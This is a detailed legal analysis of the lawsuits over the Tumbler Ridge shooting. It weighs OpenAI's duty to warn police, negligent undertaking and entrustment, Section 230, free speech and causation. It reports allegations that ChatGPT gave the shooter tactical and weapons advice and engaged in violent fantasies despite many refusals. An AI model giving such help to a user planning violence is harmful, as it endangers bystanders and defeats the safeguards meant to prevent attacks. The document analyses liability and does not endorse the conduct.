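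Judges can also admit evidence of later measures for purposes other than proving negligence, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the defendant disputes it. If an OpenAI witness testified that a looser test would have been unworkable in 2025, the plaintiffs could cite the 200 referrals the company made in one quarter of 2026. OpenAI could avoid this by conceding that a looser test was possible and arguing only that reasonable care did not require one.

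### Altman's apology as evidence

The plaintiffs plead Altman's letter to the community as an admission, and a federal court would probably let a jury see it. The hearsay rule, which keeps out many statements made outside court, does not bar a party's own statements when the other side offers them. The Federal Rules of Evidence also have no special rule excluding apologies. California has a limited one for expressions of sympathy after an accident, but it does not cover statements of fault, and a federal court would normally apply the federal rules instead.

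The regret Altman expresses in the letter does not show that OpenAI's decision not to call the police was unreasonable when the company made it. Jurors might still take his apology as an acknowledgement that OpenAI should have called, so the company could ask the judge to exclude the apology as more prejudicial than informative.

The letter could not be used to prove fault in a British Columbia court. The province's 2006 Apology Act bars courts from treating an apology as an admission or considering it when deciding who was at fault, and it defines an apology broadly enough to include words that admit wrongdoing.

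Canadian courts are more open to evidence of later safety measures. In *Sandhu v. Wellington Place Apartments* (2008), which concerned a child who fell from an apartment window, Ontario's Court of Appeal allowed the jury to hear about precautions the defendants took afterwards. That ruling does not bind judges in British Columbia, but it suggests that OpenAI's 2026 policy changes could be easier to use as evidence if the cases moved to Canada. The plaintiffs could, however, lose the use of Altman's apology. If Judge Corley kept the cases and applied British Columbia's law, she would have to decide whether the Apology Act is a rule of evidence, which the federal rules would displace, or part of the province's law on liability, which she would apply.

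## Liability for OpenAI's own conduct and for its safety review

If the plaintiffs can show that OpenAI itself made the shooter more dangerous, they don't need to compare ChatGPT with a therapist. Under *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, a defendant that helped create a danger can owe the victims a duty without any special relationship. A company can also owe a duty if it volunteered to protect people and did so carelessly (negligent undertaking). These arguments fit Tumbler Ridge better than *Tarasoff* does, because they depend on what ChatGPT wrote to the shooter and what OpenAI's staff did about her account.

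### Making the danger worse

The leading California case on creating a danger is *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). In 1970, a Los Angeles rock station had a disc jockey drive around the area and offered cash to the first listener who reached him. Two teenagers in separate cars chased him at up to 80 miles an hour and forced another motorist off the road, killing him. The station argued that it had no duty to control its listeners. The Supreme Court of California upheld the jury's verdict against it because the station itself had set off the chase and could foresee that young drivers would speed.

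OpenAI can distinguish *Weirum* in two ways. The teenagers in that case were reckless, whereas Van Rootselaar killed deliberately, and judges are slower to blame a company for someone else's deliberate crime. The station also urged its whole audience to race, while ChatGPT responds to what a user types. In *Melton v. Boustred* (2010), a California appeal court refused to extend *Weirum* to a man who had advertised an open party on MySpace. It held that hosting the party did not make him responsible when strangers attacked several guests.

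ChatGPT is similar to that party if it only gave the shooter somewhere to write, but much closer to the radio station if it helped her think through an attack.

A duty based on ChatGPT's replies would not automatically include a duty to call the police, but section 321 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts could support one. Under that section, someone who realises that their earlier act has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent the harm, even if the act seemed safe at the time. If ChatGPT had encouraged the shooter before June 2025 and the reviewers saw this, the plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI then had to act. A referral to the RCMP would have been an obvious step. This argument depends on what ChatGPT wrote before the ban.

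### What the shooter and ChatGPT wrote

Most public accounts of the conversations come from two *Mother Jones* articles. The first, published in September 2026, did not disclose its sources and described ChatGPT giving the shooter tactical advice about mass killings (The Canadian Press, *‘Horrifying’*, 2026). The second, published in November, relied on several unnamed sources and described ChatGPT giving her advice about weapons and taking part in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the attack (Joveski, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, 2026).

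When OpenAI saw the chats matters as much as what they contained. According to the September article, OpenAI closed one of the shooter's accounts because she had asked about mass killings with a "famous real-world mall as the target". This was presumably the account it banned in June 2025, since OpenAI says it did not find the other one until after the attack. The tactical advice that The Canadian Press describes in most detail appeared in the second account, according to the article. That advice includes a reply about a shooting in a classroom, which the reviewers could not have read in June.

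If this is accurate, it weakens the argument from section 321, which depends on ChatGPT having made her more dangerous before the review. It also weakens the *Tarasoff* theory, because a warning about a famous mall would not have identified the pupils of Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. But it makes the threat more credible, since a user who asks about a real place is harder to dismiss as a writer of fiction.

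A claim based directly on ChatGPT's replies avoids the timing problem. The plaintiffs have to show that OpenAI should have foreseen that its product would give this kind of help to this kind of user. As in *Weirum*, where the radio station did not know who the two teenagers were, they don't have to show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the second account. In her order opening the chat records, Judge Corley called ChatGPT's responses to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems "a central issue", The Canadian Press reported.

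OpenAI responds to these passages by saying that ChatGPT refused requests more than 1,800 times and suggested seeking help more than 500 times. IT之家 notes that this defence is not a denial that ChatGPT produced the passages.

The number of refusals means little without the number of violent requests that ChatGPT answered. If it refused 1,800 and answered ten, OpenAI could fairly say its safeguards worked nearly all the time. If it answered several thousand, the refusals would look more like exceptions. Even ten answers could matter if they were useful to someone planning an attack. The refusals are better evidence that OpenAI designed ChatGPT carefully than that ChatGPT did no harm.

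The plaintiffs also blame an autumn 2025 update to ChatGPT, which they say made it easier for the shooter to get violent content. OpenAI replies that she complained about the new version after several safety messages in a row. Her complaint suggests that the update made ChatGPT less useful to her, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT answered her other requests.

The aiding and abetting claim relies on the same conversations but is harder to prove than negligence, which requires only that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger. In California, the plaintiffs would generally have to show that OpenAI knew of the planned wrong and gave substantial help. The software's replies might count as help, but software has no knowledge in the legal sense, and the employees who read the shooter's first account did not write the replies.

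### The second account and negligent entrustment

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI told users with closed accounts how to come back. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* also reports that customer service encouraged people to return after OpenAI deactivated their accounts. If so, OpenAI banned a user whom its staff had linked to gun violence while telling banned users in general that they could return.

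This allegation supports a claim of negligent entrustment, which means carelessly supplying something to a person who is likely to use it dangerously. Section 390 of the Restatement (Second) sets out the rule, and the usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), a mother begged a Missouri gun shop not to sell a weapon to her severely mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter a gun anyway, and she used it to kill her father. The Missouri Supreme Court allowed the mother's negligent entrustment claim to proceed.

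The ban is good evidence for the plaintiffs here, because by June 2025 OpenAI had decided that this particular person should not have ChatGPT. They would still have to overcome three problems:

- OpenAI says it did not know that the second account was hers. The gun shop knew exactly who its customer was.
- Section 390 concerns physical goods, and a court might not treat access to an online service as the same thing.
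- The daughter in *Delana* used the gun itself to kill. Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT and then killed with guns that she had obtained elsewhere.

Proof that customer service wrote to Van Rootselaar herself would help with the first problem. Evidence of a general practice of inviting banned users back would be weaker, but it could still show that OpenAI made its ban easy to evade. A company that closes accounts over planned violence could reasonably leave those users out of such invitations. The allegation is therefore probably more useful as evidence of carelessness than as a separate claim.

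### Taking on the job of screening for violence

The plaintiffs set out the theory of negligent undertaking in paragraphs 114 to 122 of the complaint. They argue that OpenAI took on the job of finding users who were planning violence, and that it did the job carelessly when it left the police out. The rule comes from section 324A of the Restatement (Second), which the Supreme Court of California applied in *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998) and *Paz v. State of California* (2000). The plaintiffs must establish all of the following:

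1. OpenAI undertook to provide a service to someone else.
2. It should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect third persons.
3. It performed the service carelessly.
4. Its carelessness resulted in physical harm.
5. The carelessness increased the risk of harm, or OpenAI had taken over a duty that somebody else owed the victims, or the harm came about because someone relied on OpenAI.

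OpenAI can hardly deny that it ran a review, since Mother Jones (2026) reports that the company has confirmed the automated flag, the staff debate about the police, and the ban. But it can deny that the review was a service to anyone else. Its reviewers were enforcing its own usage policy, much as a shop watches its cameras for thieves to protect itself. The plaintiffs' best answer is that a rule against planning violence exists mainly to protect people outside the company, particularly when breaking it can lead to a referral to the police.

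The fifth requirement is the hardest for them to meet.

#### Did the review increase the risk?

A court would compare what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI had never reviewed the account. In *Paz*, a developer had agreed to install traffic lights at a dangerous junction but had not finished when a motorcyclist crashed there. The court held that the delay did not increase the risk, because the junction was no more dangerous than it had been before the agreement.

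*Paz* is a serious problem for the plaintiffs. A referral might have made Tumbler Ridge safer, but failing to make one left the town about as safe as it would have been with no review at all. The plaintiffs need evidence that the ban itself made matters worse. For instance, it could have taught the shooter that somebody was reading her messages and that she should be more careful about what she wrote. The advice ChatGPT reportedly gave her through her second account makes this plausible. OpenAI would reply that the ban also kept her off ChatGPT for a while, and that nobody would want it to leave such an account open.

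#### Did OpenAI take over someone else's duty?

This condition applies when a defendant takes over work that another party is responsible for, as a contractor does when a landlord hires it to maintain a building's lifts. The RCMP investigates threats in Tumbler Ridge, and the school has to take care of its pupils, but neither had handed any of that work to OpenAI or had any agreement with the company. The police also remained free to act on what they already knew about the shooter.

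#### Did anyone rely on the review?

Relying on a service normally means doing something differently because of it. If OpenAI had promised the RCMP that it would report every violent user, and the police had stopped looking for online threats as a result, the plaintiffs would have a strong case. No such promise is known. OpenAI's August 2025 post was noncommittal and came after the ban, and a parent in Tumbler Ridge is unlikely to have read it and skipped a precaution because of it.

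Even if the plaintiffs won on one of these points, OpenAI might not have had a duty to call the police about this account. A volunteer's duty extends only as far as the job they took on. OpenAI can argue that it undertook to refer imminent threats and that its staff found none. The plaintiffs would then have to prove that the account met OpenAI's own test, or that the company had taken on the wider job of protecting the public from users it considered dangerous.

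Unlike the comparison with a therapist, this theory relies on the human review. But on the evidence so far, OpenAI has a good chance of defeating it under *Paz*.

### Would liability punish companies for monitoring?

Lior's worry that companies might stop monitoring conversations is especially strong for negligent undertaking, because a company that never looks for violent users cannot be liable for looking carelessly. If they stopped monitoring, the public would lose the referrals that companies make now.

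In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge treated an online service as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because the service screened its message boards. Services that didn't screen their boards had a better defence. Congress responded the next year with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, part of which protects online services that restrict objectionable material in good faith. That part could have protected OpenAI if Van Rootselaar had sued over the ban, but it doesn't address OpenAI's failure to tell anyone else about her.

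The plaintiffs can reply that section 324A already limits the problem, because a company that monitors its users is not liable just for missing something. That is a fair reply, but the same limits make the plaintiffs' own claim difficult.

Their better reply is the argument from *Weirum*. A company that stopped monitoring could still be liable for what its chatbot wrote, and it would be less able to find out when the chatbot was helping dangerous people. Own-conduct liability therefore gives companies a reason to keep monitoring, which liability for negligent undertaking alone discourages at least a little.

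### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230's better-known protection, against liability as the publisher of what users post, helps OpenAI only if someone else provided ChatGPT's replies. Van Rootselaar supplied the prompts, but OpenAI's model composed the answers, and the law does not protect a company from claims about content it helped create. At oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, US Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection, but his remark was not a ruling. OpenAI could argue that the model only rearranges text from users and its training data, but that is hard to argue about advice that nobody had written before.

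Section 230 is an even weaker defence to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police. As with the warning in *Doe v. Internet Brands*, a call to the RCMP would not have required the company to edit or remove anything.

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs need to frame their negligent undertaking theory slightly more carefully because of *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009). In that case, a Yahoo executive promised a woman that the company would take down fake profiles her former boyfriend had posted, but it didn't. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her negligent undertaking claim because removing profiles is a publisher's job, although she could still sue over the broken promise. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can avoid *Barnes* by describing OpenAI's undertaking as one to alert the police, rather than one to keep violent material off ChatGPT, which a court could compare to removing profiles.

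Negligent entrustment is probably the claim most vulnerable to a Section 230 defense. In *Fields v. Twitter* (2016), a federal trial judge in San Francisco dismissed a claim that Twitter had supplied accounts to the Islamic State, holding that deciding who may have an account is part of publishing. But people used those accounts to send messages to one another, while a ChatGPT account mainly gives the user text from OpenAI's model.

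The First Amendment matters most to claims about ChatGPT's replies. California courts have often refused to hold publishers and broadcasters liable for violence that their work allegedly inspired. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), a girl sued NBC after children attacked her in a way that resembled a scene in a television film it had broadcast. The Court of Appeal rejected her claim because NBC had not incited the attack, meaning it had not urged anyone to commit immediate violence.

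The plaintiffs can answer with *Weirum*, where the station also raised a free speech defense. The court replied that the First Amendment "does not sanction the infliction of physical injury merely because achieved by word". They can also cite *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a contract killer had followed a published murder manual. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher from a claim for aiding and abetting. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI would not concede such intent, and it can cite the refusals as evidence against it.

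Tactical advice to one person is still very different from a film shown to millions. The plaintiffs would have a stronger claim based on that advice than on the violent fantasies, which look more like fiction even if they were disturbing.

The First Amendment is much less relevant to OpenAI's silence towards the police. The company could object that a duty to report forces it to speak, but laws already require many people, including doctors who suspect child abuse, to report facts to the authorities.

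OpenAI may have raised either defence in the Tumbler Ridge cases, but Weichel and IT之家 mention neither in their accounts of its motions. The free speech dispute that Law360 reported is from the Florida State suit.

### *Garcia* and later chatbot cases

The first major American ruling on whether a chatbot company owes its users a duty of care came in a Florida case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, spent months talking to its chatbots and then killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed.

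Under Florida law, a defendant that creates a foreseeable risk generally owes a duty of care to the people it endangers. Conway held that Garcia had adequately alleged such a duty because the company had released a product that put users at foreseeable risk. She did not need to find that the chatbot was a therapist or that the company had a special relationship with the boy. She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment, though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. Character Technologies had not asked her to dismiss the case under Section 230.

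*Garcia* supports the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' argument that OpenAI is liable for its own conduct much more than their argument that it had a duty to warn. Its reasoning resembles that of *Weirum*, since both cases concern a company that allegedly created the danger. But the ruling does not bind Judge Corley, and Judge Conway decided only that the claims could go forward. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed her decision.

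A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* two days before the *Garcia* ruling. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused him of embezzlement. The judge found no negligence, partly because OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. Defamation has its own rules, and the journalist had not believed the false statement. But OpenAI might similarly argue that its refusals and safety messages show it took reasonable care, even though some harmful replies got through.

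These rulings have not settled whether a chatbot company owes a duty to strangers. In December 2026, IT之家 still described the duty of care, both to users and to people they might harm, as a major legal question for the whole AI industry. *Garcia* involved a chatbot user, Setzer, so the Tumbler Ridge victims, who were not users, need a court to extend it to people whom a user attacks.

*First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in December 2025, raises that issue in a simpler form. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that she was spying on him. If that is true, ChatGPT helped direct his suspicion at the person he killed. The reported Tumbler Ridge conversations include advice about a classroom, but the public accounts do not describe ChatGPT encouraging the shooter to attack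 anyone in particular.

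## Would a warning have prevented the attack?

Even if OpenAI owed the victims a duty and breached it, the failure-to-warn claim fails unless a referral in June 2025 would probably have stopped the attack eight months later. Nobody outside the RCMP knows how its officers would have responded to a referral, and the officers may not be sure either.

### The substantial-factor test

California jurors decide causation by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The state's standard instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. OpenAI's silence would not have to be the only cause of the deaths, or even the main one.

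But conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the "but for" test, and the Supreme Court of California confirmed in *Viner v. Sweet* (2003) that the substantial-factor test normally includes it. The main exception is for two causes that would each have been enough alone, such as two fires that merge and burn down a house. That exception does not help the plaintiffs, because OpenAI's silence alone could not have killed anyone.

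*Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001) shows how hard it can be to prove that a precaution would have prevented an attack. Three men attacked Sherry Saelzler while she was delivering a parcel to a large apartment complex. The owners knew about frequent crime there, and her security expert thought that better security would have prevented the attack. The court still ruled for the owners without a trial. Nobody had identified the men, so she could not show that guards or working gates would have kept them out. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs know who their attacker was, but they too have to prove that a warning to police would have prevented the attack.

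California courts generally do not compensate people for losing a chance of a better outcome. An appeal court applied this rule to a late cancer diagnosis in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991). If a referral had a 40% chance of preventing the attack, the plaintiffs would therefore recover nothing on this claim, rather than 40% of their losses.

### When someone else commits the crime

A later crime can relieve a careless defendant of liability if it is a "superseding cause". California treats this as a defence, so OpenAI would have to prove that it could not reasonably have foreseen this type of crime. That would be difficult if its own safety team had warned of gun violence.

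The plaintiffs' best precedent is probably *Landeros v. Flood*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in the same summer as *Tarasoff*. A doctor treated an 11-month-old girl for a leg fracture that looked like it was caused by twisting, and sent her home without reporting suspected abuse. Her mother and the mother's partner injured her again. A second hospital then reported the abuse, and the authorities took her into protective custody. The court held that the later beatings did not automatically excuse the first doctor, because a jury could find that a careful doctor would have foreseen them.

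Like the Tumbler Ridge litigation, *Landeros* concerns a failure to report danger to the authorities. But in *Landeros* the second hospital's report gave the jury good evidence of what an earlier report would have achieved, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have no comparable evidence.

OpenAI can answer with *State Department of State Hospitals v. Superior Court* (2015). California law required two evaluations of a sex offender before his release from prison, and the department allegedly arranged only one. Four days after his release, he raped and murdered a girl. The same court held that the link between the missing evaluation and her death was too remote, because keeping him locked up would have depended on further decisions by evaluators, prosecutors and a court.

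After a referral to the RCMP, other people would also have had to make a series of decisions. The plaintiffs can reply that police can visit a house the same day, whereas committing a sex offender takes a trial. Judge Corley could dismiss the claim because the effect of a warning depended on those decisions, but she would more likely wait for evidence of what the police would have done.

### What the RCMP already knew

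Police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health and self-harm concerns, according to Q107's *Father of Tumbler Ridge school shooter issues statement*. They sometimes took her into custody for assessment (Global News, *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history*, 2026). An FBI agent also swore that she spent time in an institution after setting fire to her room (The Canadian Press, *FBI reveals what was in the killer's mind in Tumbler Ridge, B.C.*, 2026).

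About two years before the attack, officers seized guns from the home under the Criminal Code. Global News (2026) reported that the lawful owner went to court and got them back. According to the website Unpublished, police laid no charges, and the shooter's own firearms licence expired in 2024.

Lawyers who spoke to CTV News asked why the guns went back to a home where police had apprehended the shooter under the province's Mental Health Act. Elenore Sturko, a provincial legislator and former RCMP officer, told CJDC-TV that owners have a legal right to apply for the return of seized guns. The return may therefore have been lawful, but the arguments that persuaded the court are not public.

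The plaintiffs can argue that this history made a referral unusually valuable. An officer might not act on a report of violent chats from an unknown teenager, but looking up this name would have revealed a psychiatric history and guns in the same house. OpenAI can argue that the police already knew the most alarming facts and had already tried hospital care and a gun seizure without preventing the attack.

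Going by what the RCMP has disclosed, the plaintiffs have a good answer to that. The earlier visits mainly concerned danger to Van Rootselaar herself, whereas a referral would have told officers that she was writing about killing other people. It might also have given them a reason to oppose returning the guns, or to go back to court if the owner already had them.

### What police could have done in summer 2025

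Even without enough evidence for a criminal charge, the RCMP could use several less drastic measures under Canadian law, though most required more than a report of disturbing chats.

| Measure | What it required | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|
| Wellness check | Nothing to knock and ask questions; consent, a warrant or an emergency to go inside | One visit |
| Apprehension under the Mental Health Act | An apparent mental disorder and behaviour likely to endanger her or others | Until a doctor examined her; one medical certificate allowed 48 hours in hospital, and a second up to a month, which doctors could renew |
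| Weapons seizure | Reasonable grounds to believe that she had a weapon and that this was unsafe; also a warrant, unless the danger made getting one impracticable | Police had 30 days to ask a court to keep the weapons from her |
| Weapons prohibition | A judge's finding that her having weapons was undesirable for safety | Up to five years, or 30 days for an emergency order |
| Peace bond | Reasonable grounds to fear a serious violent offence, and the attorney general's consent | Usually up to 12 months |

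A peace bond is a court order to keep the peace and obey conditions, which can include having no weapons. The kind listed here does not require a named victim, so the lack of an identifiable target, which is a problem for the *Tarasoff* theory, would not have ruled it out. If Van Rootselaar was still 17, a youth court would have heard the application.

Police could have justified a wellness check more easily than the other measures, but the shooter could also have got through it more easily, for instance by telling the officers that she was writing fiction. When deciding whether to apprehend someone, officers may rely on information they receive, so they could have considered the chats alongside her history. A doctor would still have had to decide that she needed to be in hospital, and she could have been home well before February.

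A long prohibition or a peace bond imposed that summer could still have been in force on the day of the attack. Neither would have physically stopped her from taking a relative's gun. But once a court bars someone from having weapons, police can ask the court to restrict the weapons of a person who lives with them. That would have required police and a judge to consider the whole household.

### Where the guns came from

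Removing weapons from the home would have helped only if the shooter had no other way to get a gun. Three days after the attack, B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that the force had never seized either the main gun used at the school, whose origin was unknown, or the shotgun it believed she used at home.

US court documents have since complicated this account. In October, US prosecutors charged James Bryant of Washington State with conspiring with her. The Canadian Press' *FBI documents on Tumbler Ridge murders reveal gaps in Canadian gun control* (2026) reports that the FBI's complaint includes chats in which she allegedly planned to use an SKS semi-automatic rifle that police had confiscated and returned. Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge* also describes an allegation that she used a returned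 gun in the attack.

Both accounts can be true. Police recovered two guns at the school, and the February statement covered only the main one. The shooter may also have planned to use the SKS and then chosen another weapon. The RCMP has not named the weapons.

The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026) reports that Bryant told officers she stole guns and ammunition from the family's safe and hid them in her room. If she had already done this by summer 2025, a search might have found them. If she did it later, the police would have had to remove the guns in the safe too. In August 2024, her mother posted a photo of about half a dozen long guns in a cabinet, according to CJME.

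The shooter may have had other sources of guns. In 2025 she sent Bryant photos showing what a retired RCMP weapons officer identified as a KRISS Vector, a submachine gun that Canada banned in 2024. The photos don't prove that she owned it. But if she could get a banned weapon, or if the main gun came from outside the home, emptying the safe might not have stopped her. The origin of the main gun is probably the most important missing fact about causation.

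### The months after the ban

Much of the known planning came after OpenAI closed the account. *‘I shot them’* (Holliday, 2026) reports that in August 2025 Van Rootselaar told Bryant she wanted to commit the deadliest mass shooting in Canadian history. She preferred a mall and claimed not to want a school, but added that "there's just so many reasons why it's ideal". The FBI alleges that Bryant gave her money and helped with her plans. Bryant has not yet stood trial.

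The two exchanged almost 74,000 texts between 1 August and the day of the attack (The Canadian Press, *A timeline before and after mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, B.C.*, 2026), or about 380 a day. OpenAI can argue that these messages, which its reviewers never saw, show that the shooter developed her plan after June with someone else's encouragement. But if she had already asked ChatGPT about mass killings at a mall, as Mother Jones reported, the later messages look more like a continuation of earlier planning.

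An investigator could also have found plenty in the messages, but police would have needed legal authority to search her phone, and Discord, which carried the conversations, reported them only after the attack. A referral in June might at least have given officers a reason to return to the house in the autumn.

If the allegations about Bryant are true, they could reduce the damages OpenAI pays, but they would not excuse it, since an event can have several causes. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a jury assigned 75% of the fault for a shooting outside a bar to the gunman and 20% to the bar for poor security. The bar had to pay only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. A Tumbler Ridge jury could similarly divide the fault between the shooter, Bryant and OpenAI.

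### How the odds multiply

Suppose there was a 0.7 chance that police would have acted on a referral. If they acted, there was a 0.6 chance that they would have removed the weapons. If they removed them, there was a 0.6 chance that she would not have found another gun in eight months. These numbers are invented, but they show why the burden of proof is hard to meet:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Although each step is more likely than not, the chance that a warning would have prevented the attack is about one in four. If three steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 0.8 for their combined probability to exceed one half.

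A jury need not reason this way. The judge would ask the jurors whether OpenAI's silence was a substantial factor, and they could answer from the evidence as a whole without estimating any probabilities. California courts are also wary of invented probabilities. In *People v. Collins* (1968), a prosecutor multiplied made-up figures to suggest a one in twelve million chance that another couple matched the description of two robbers. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction, partly because no evidence supported the figures.

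The example also leaves out every other way the police could have prevented the attack. A hospital stay might have led to effective treatment, or her mother might have changed the lock on the safe after an officer's visit. If such possibilities had a combined 0.35 chance of preventing the attack when the gun removal failed, the total chance would rise to about 0.51, just enough for the plaintiffs to win. The 0.35 is invented, like the other numbers in the example.

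Evidence could change the odds much more. If an RCMP officer testified that the force would have visited the house that day, a jury could treat the first step as nearly certain. With the other two probabilities unchanged, the overall probability would still be only 0.36, so the plaintiffs would also need good evidence about the guns or another way the police could have stopped her.

### What discovery and the inquest could show

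OpenAI's records should show what a referral could have contained. A report with the shooter's name, her location and a message about guns at home would have been far more useful than one with only an email address and a few violent passages. The plaintiffs could also ask how the RCMP handled OpenAI's later referrals, if it received any. The one arrest that OpenAI has publicised, in Brazil, is weak evidence of what usually happens after a referral.

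The RCMP's evidence will be harder to get because the witnesses and records are in British Columbia, as OpenAI stressed in the motions that Weichel reported. Judge Corley can ask a Canadian court for help, but that takes time and the court may refuse. British Columbia's lawsuit makes part of this easier, because a plaintiff must hand over relevant documents that it controls. But the RCMP is a federal force, so the province may not control its files.

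If the plaintiffs can't get crucial evidence, they might ask the judge to make OpenAI prove that a referral would not have prevented the attack. The Supreme Court of California shifted the burden of proof this way in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), after a father and son drowned unseen in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. But the motel had broken a safety statute, and OpenAI broke no comparable law by not alerting police. The court also later refused to shift the burden in Saelzler's case.

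The police investigation has not settled the question either. In May, the province's public safety minister said it was in its final stages (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general to provide update on legal options*, 2026). It was still active in late September, when RCMP Commissioner Mike Duheme declined to give an end date (Bronskill, *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details*, 2026).

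British Columbia's coroners service has announced an inquest, a public hearing into the deaths, and Duheme has promised the RCMP's full participation. No findings are public yet. An inquest jury can recommend changes but cannot decide who was legally responsible. Officers' evidence about the earlier visits and the returned guns could still help a California court determine what police would have done with a referral.

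## Privacy, false alarms and the cost of a duty to report

Any duty that a court recognised in the Tumbler Ridge cases would also apply to other users whose messages alarm OpenAI's reviewers, and most such users will never attack anyone. OpenAI cites their privacy as a reason for its caution about reporting users to police, but that reason is much weaker because the law did not forbid the company to call the RCMP.

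### Was OpenAI free to call the RCMP?

The main obstacle in American law would be the Stored Communications Act. According to Lawfare, the act makes unauthorised access to stored messages a crime, restricts when providers can disclose them, and sets rules for American agencies that demand them. The restriction on disclosure, in section 2702 of title 18 of the US Code, applies to companies that carry electronic messages for the public and to companies that store or process data for customers.

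Those companies may not knowingly reveal what a customer's messages contain unless an exception applies. The emergency exception, as FindLaw reproduces it, lets a provider tell "a governmental entity" if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The Act defines a governmental entity as an agency of the United States, a state or a local government, according to OpenJurist's *18 USC 2711*. The RCMP is not such an agency, so if the Act applied to ChatGPT, this exception would not have allowed OpenAI to send the shooter's chats straight to the Canadian police.

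A separate exception for foreign governments would not have helped either, because it requires an order from the foreign government under an agreement with the United States. The RCMP could not have ordered OpenAI to produce chats that police did not know existed. According to the official code published by GovInfo, Congress added the exception in 2018 after finding that American law might stop providers from handing over data that other countries had ordered them to produce.

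Even so, the Act would have left OpenAI with other ways to alert police. It could have told the FBI and let the FBI tell the RCMP, much as it did in the Brazilian case it later publicised. This route still requires a good-faith belief that there is an emergency, so OpenAI could argue that the route was unavailable in June 2025 because its staff had found no imminent planning.

The narrow definition of a governmental entity also helps the plaintiffs. The Act restricts the disclosure of customer records, such as a name or an email address, only when the recipient is a governmental entity. The RCMP falls outside that definition, so OpenAI could have given it the shooter's name even without an emergency. A summary of what she had written would probably count as the contents of her messages, so the police might have received her name with little explanation, though they already knew it from several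 visits to her home.

A provider may also disclose a message if the sender or the intended recipient consents. OpenAI tells users in its privacy policy that it may share their data to protect people's safety, but a court might doubt that accepting the policy counts as consent to a police report. OpenAI could also have argued that it was the intended recipient, because the shooter was writing to its software and not to another person.

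#### Does the Act cover chatbots?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to ChatGPT. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* argues that it probably prevents people in civil lawsuits from using a subpoena to get a user's chats from OpenAI. Stanford CIS (2026) examined a US government affidavit that seemed to treat ChatGPT's prompts and responses as stored communications. However, the affidavit did not make clear which of the Act's two types of provider OpenAI was, and Stanford CIS warned that the government might have copied the wording from a template for email warrants.

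The Act's wording leaves some doubt about whether it protects ChatGPT conversations. The part about storage and processing protects messages only if the provider has no authority to read them for any other purpose, but OpenAI reads some chats to enforce its usage policy and uses many to improve its models. The part about carrying messages fits email better than a conversation with the company's own product.

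OpenAI also contacted the RCMP itself after the attack, as the force confirmed to the Vancouver Sun, so it did not act as if American law prevented it from dealing with Canadian police. O'Leary attributed the June decision to OpenAI's own threshold and mentioned no legal barrier. The company could still say that it shared only what the Act allows, but then it could have shared as much in June.

### The order to unseal the chats

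OpenAI relied on the Act in the California litigation to try to keep the shooter's chats sealed. In her order of 3 December 2026, Judge Corley held that the company had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, The Canadian Press reported. OpenAI had to prove this because a party that wants to keep court records secret has to justify it. Another judge could find that the Act does apply if given better arguments, for instance in a case about a subpoena.

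The ruling still makes it harder for OpenAI to argue before the same judge that the Act stopped it from calling the RCMP. As far as public reports show, the company has not made that argument, perhaps because it would be hard to reconcile with the claim that it considered a referral and decided against one on the merits.

OpenAI also cited the RCMP's investigation and British Columbia's privacy law as reasons for secrecy. Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked her to seal anything and that the province opposed sealing. She called OpenAI's reference to the privacy law "vague" and said nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in the month or more the motions had been pending. She considered a blanket sealing request especially inappropriate because the press had already made much of the material public.

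She set the release for 8 December but, at the plaintiffs' request, redacted passages in which ChatGPT allegedly gave tactical advice or guidance on making weapons and explosives. She refused their request to remove possible sexual content involving a minor.

### What Canadian privacy law allowed

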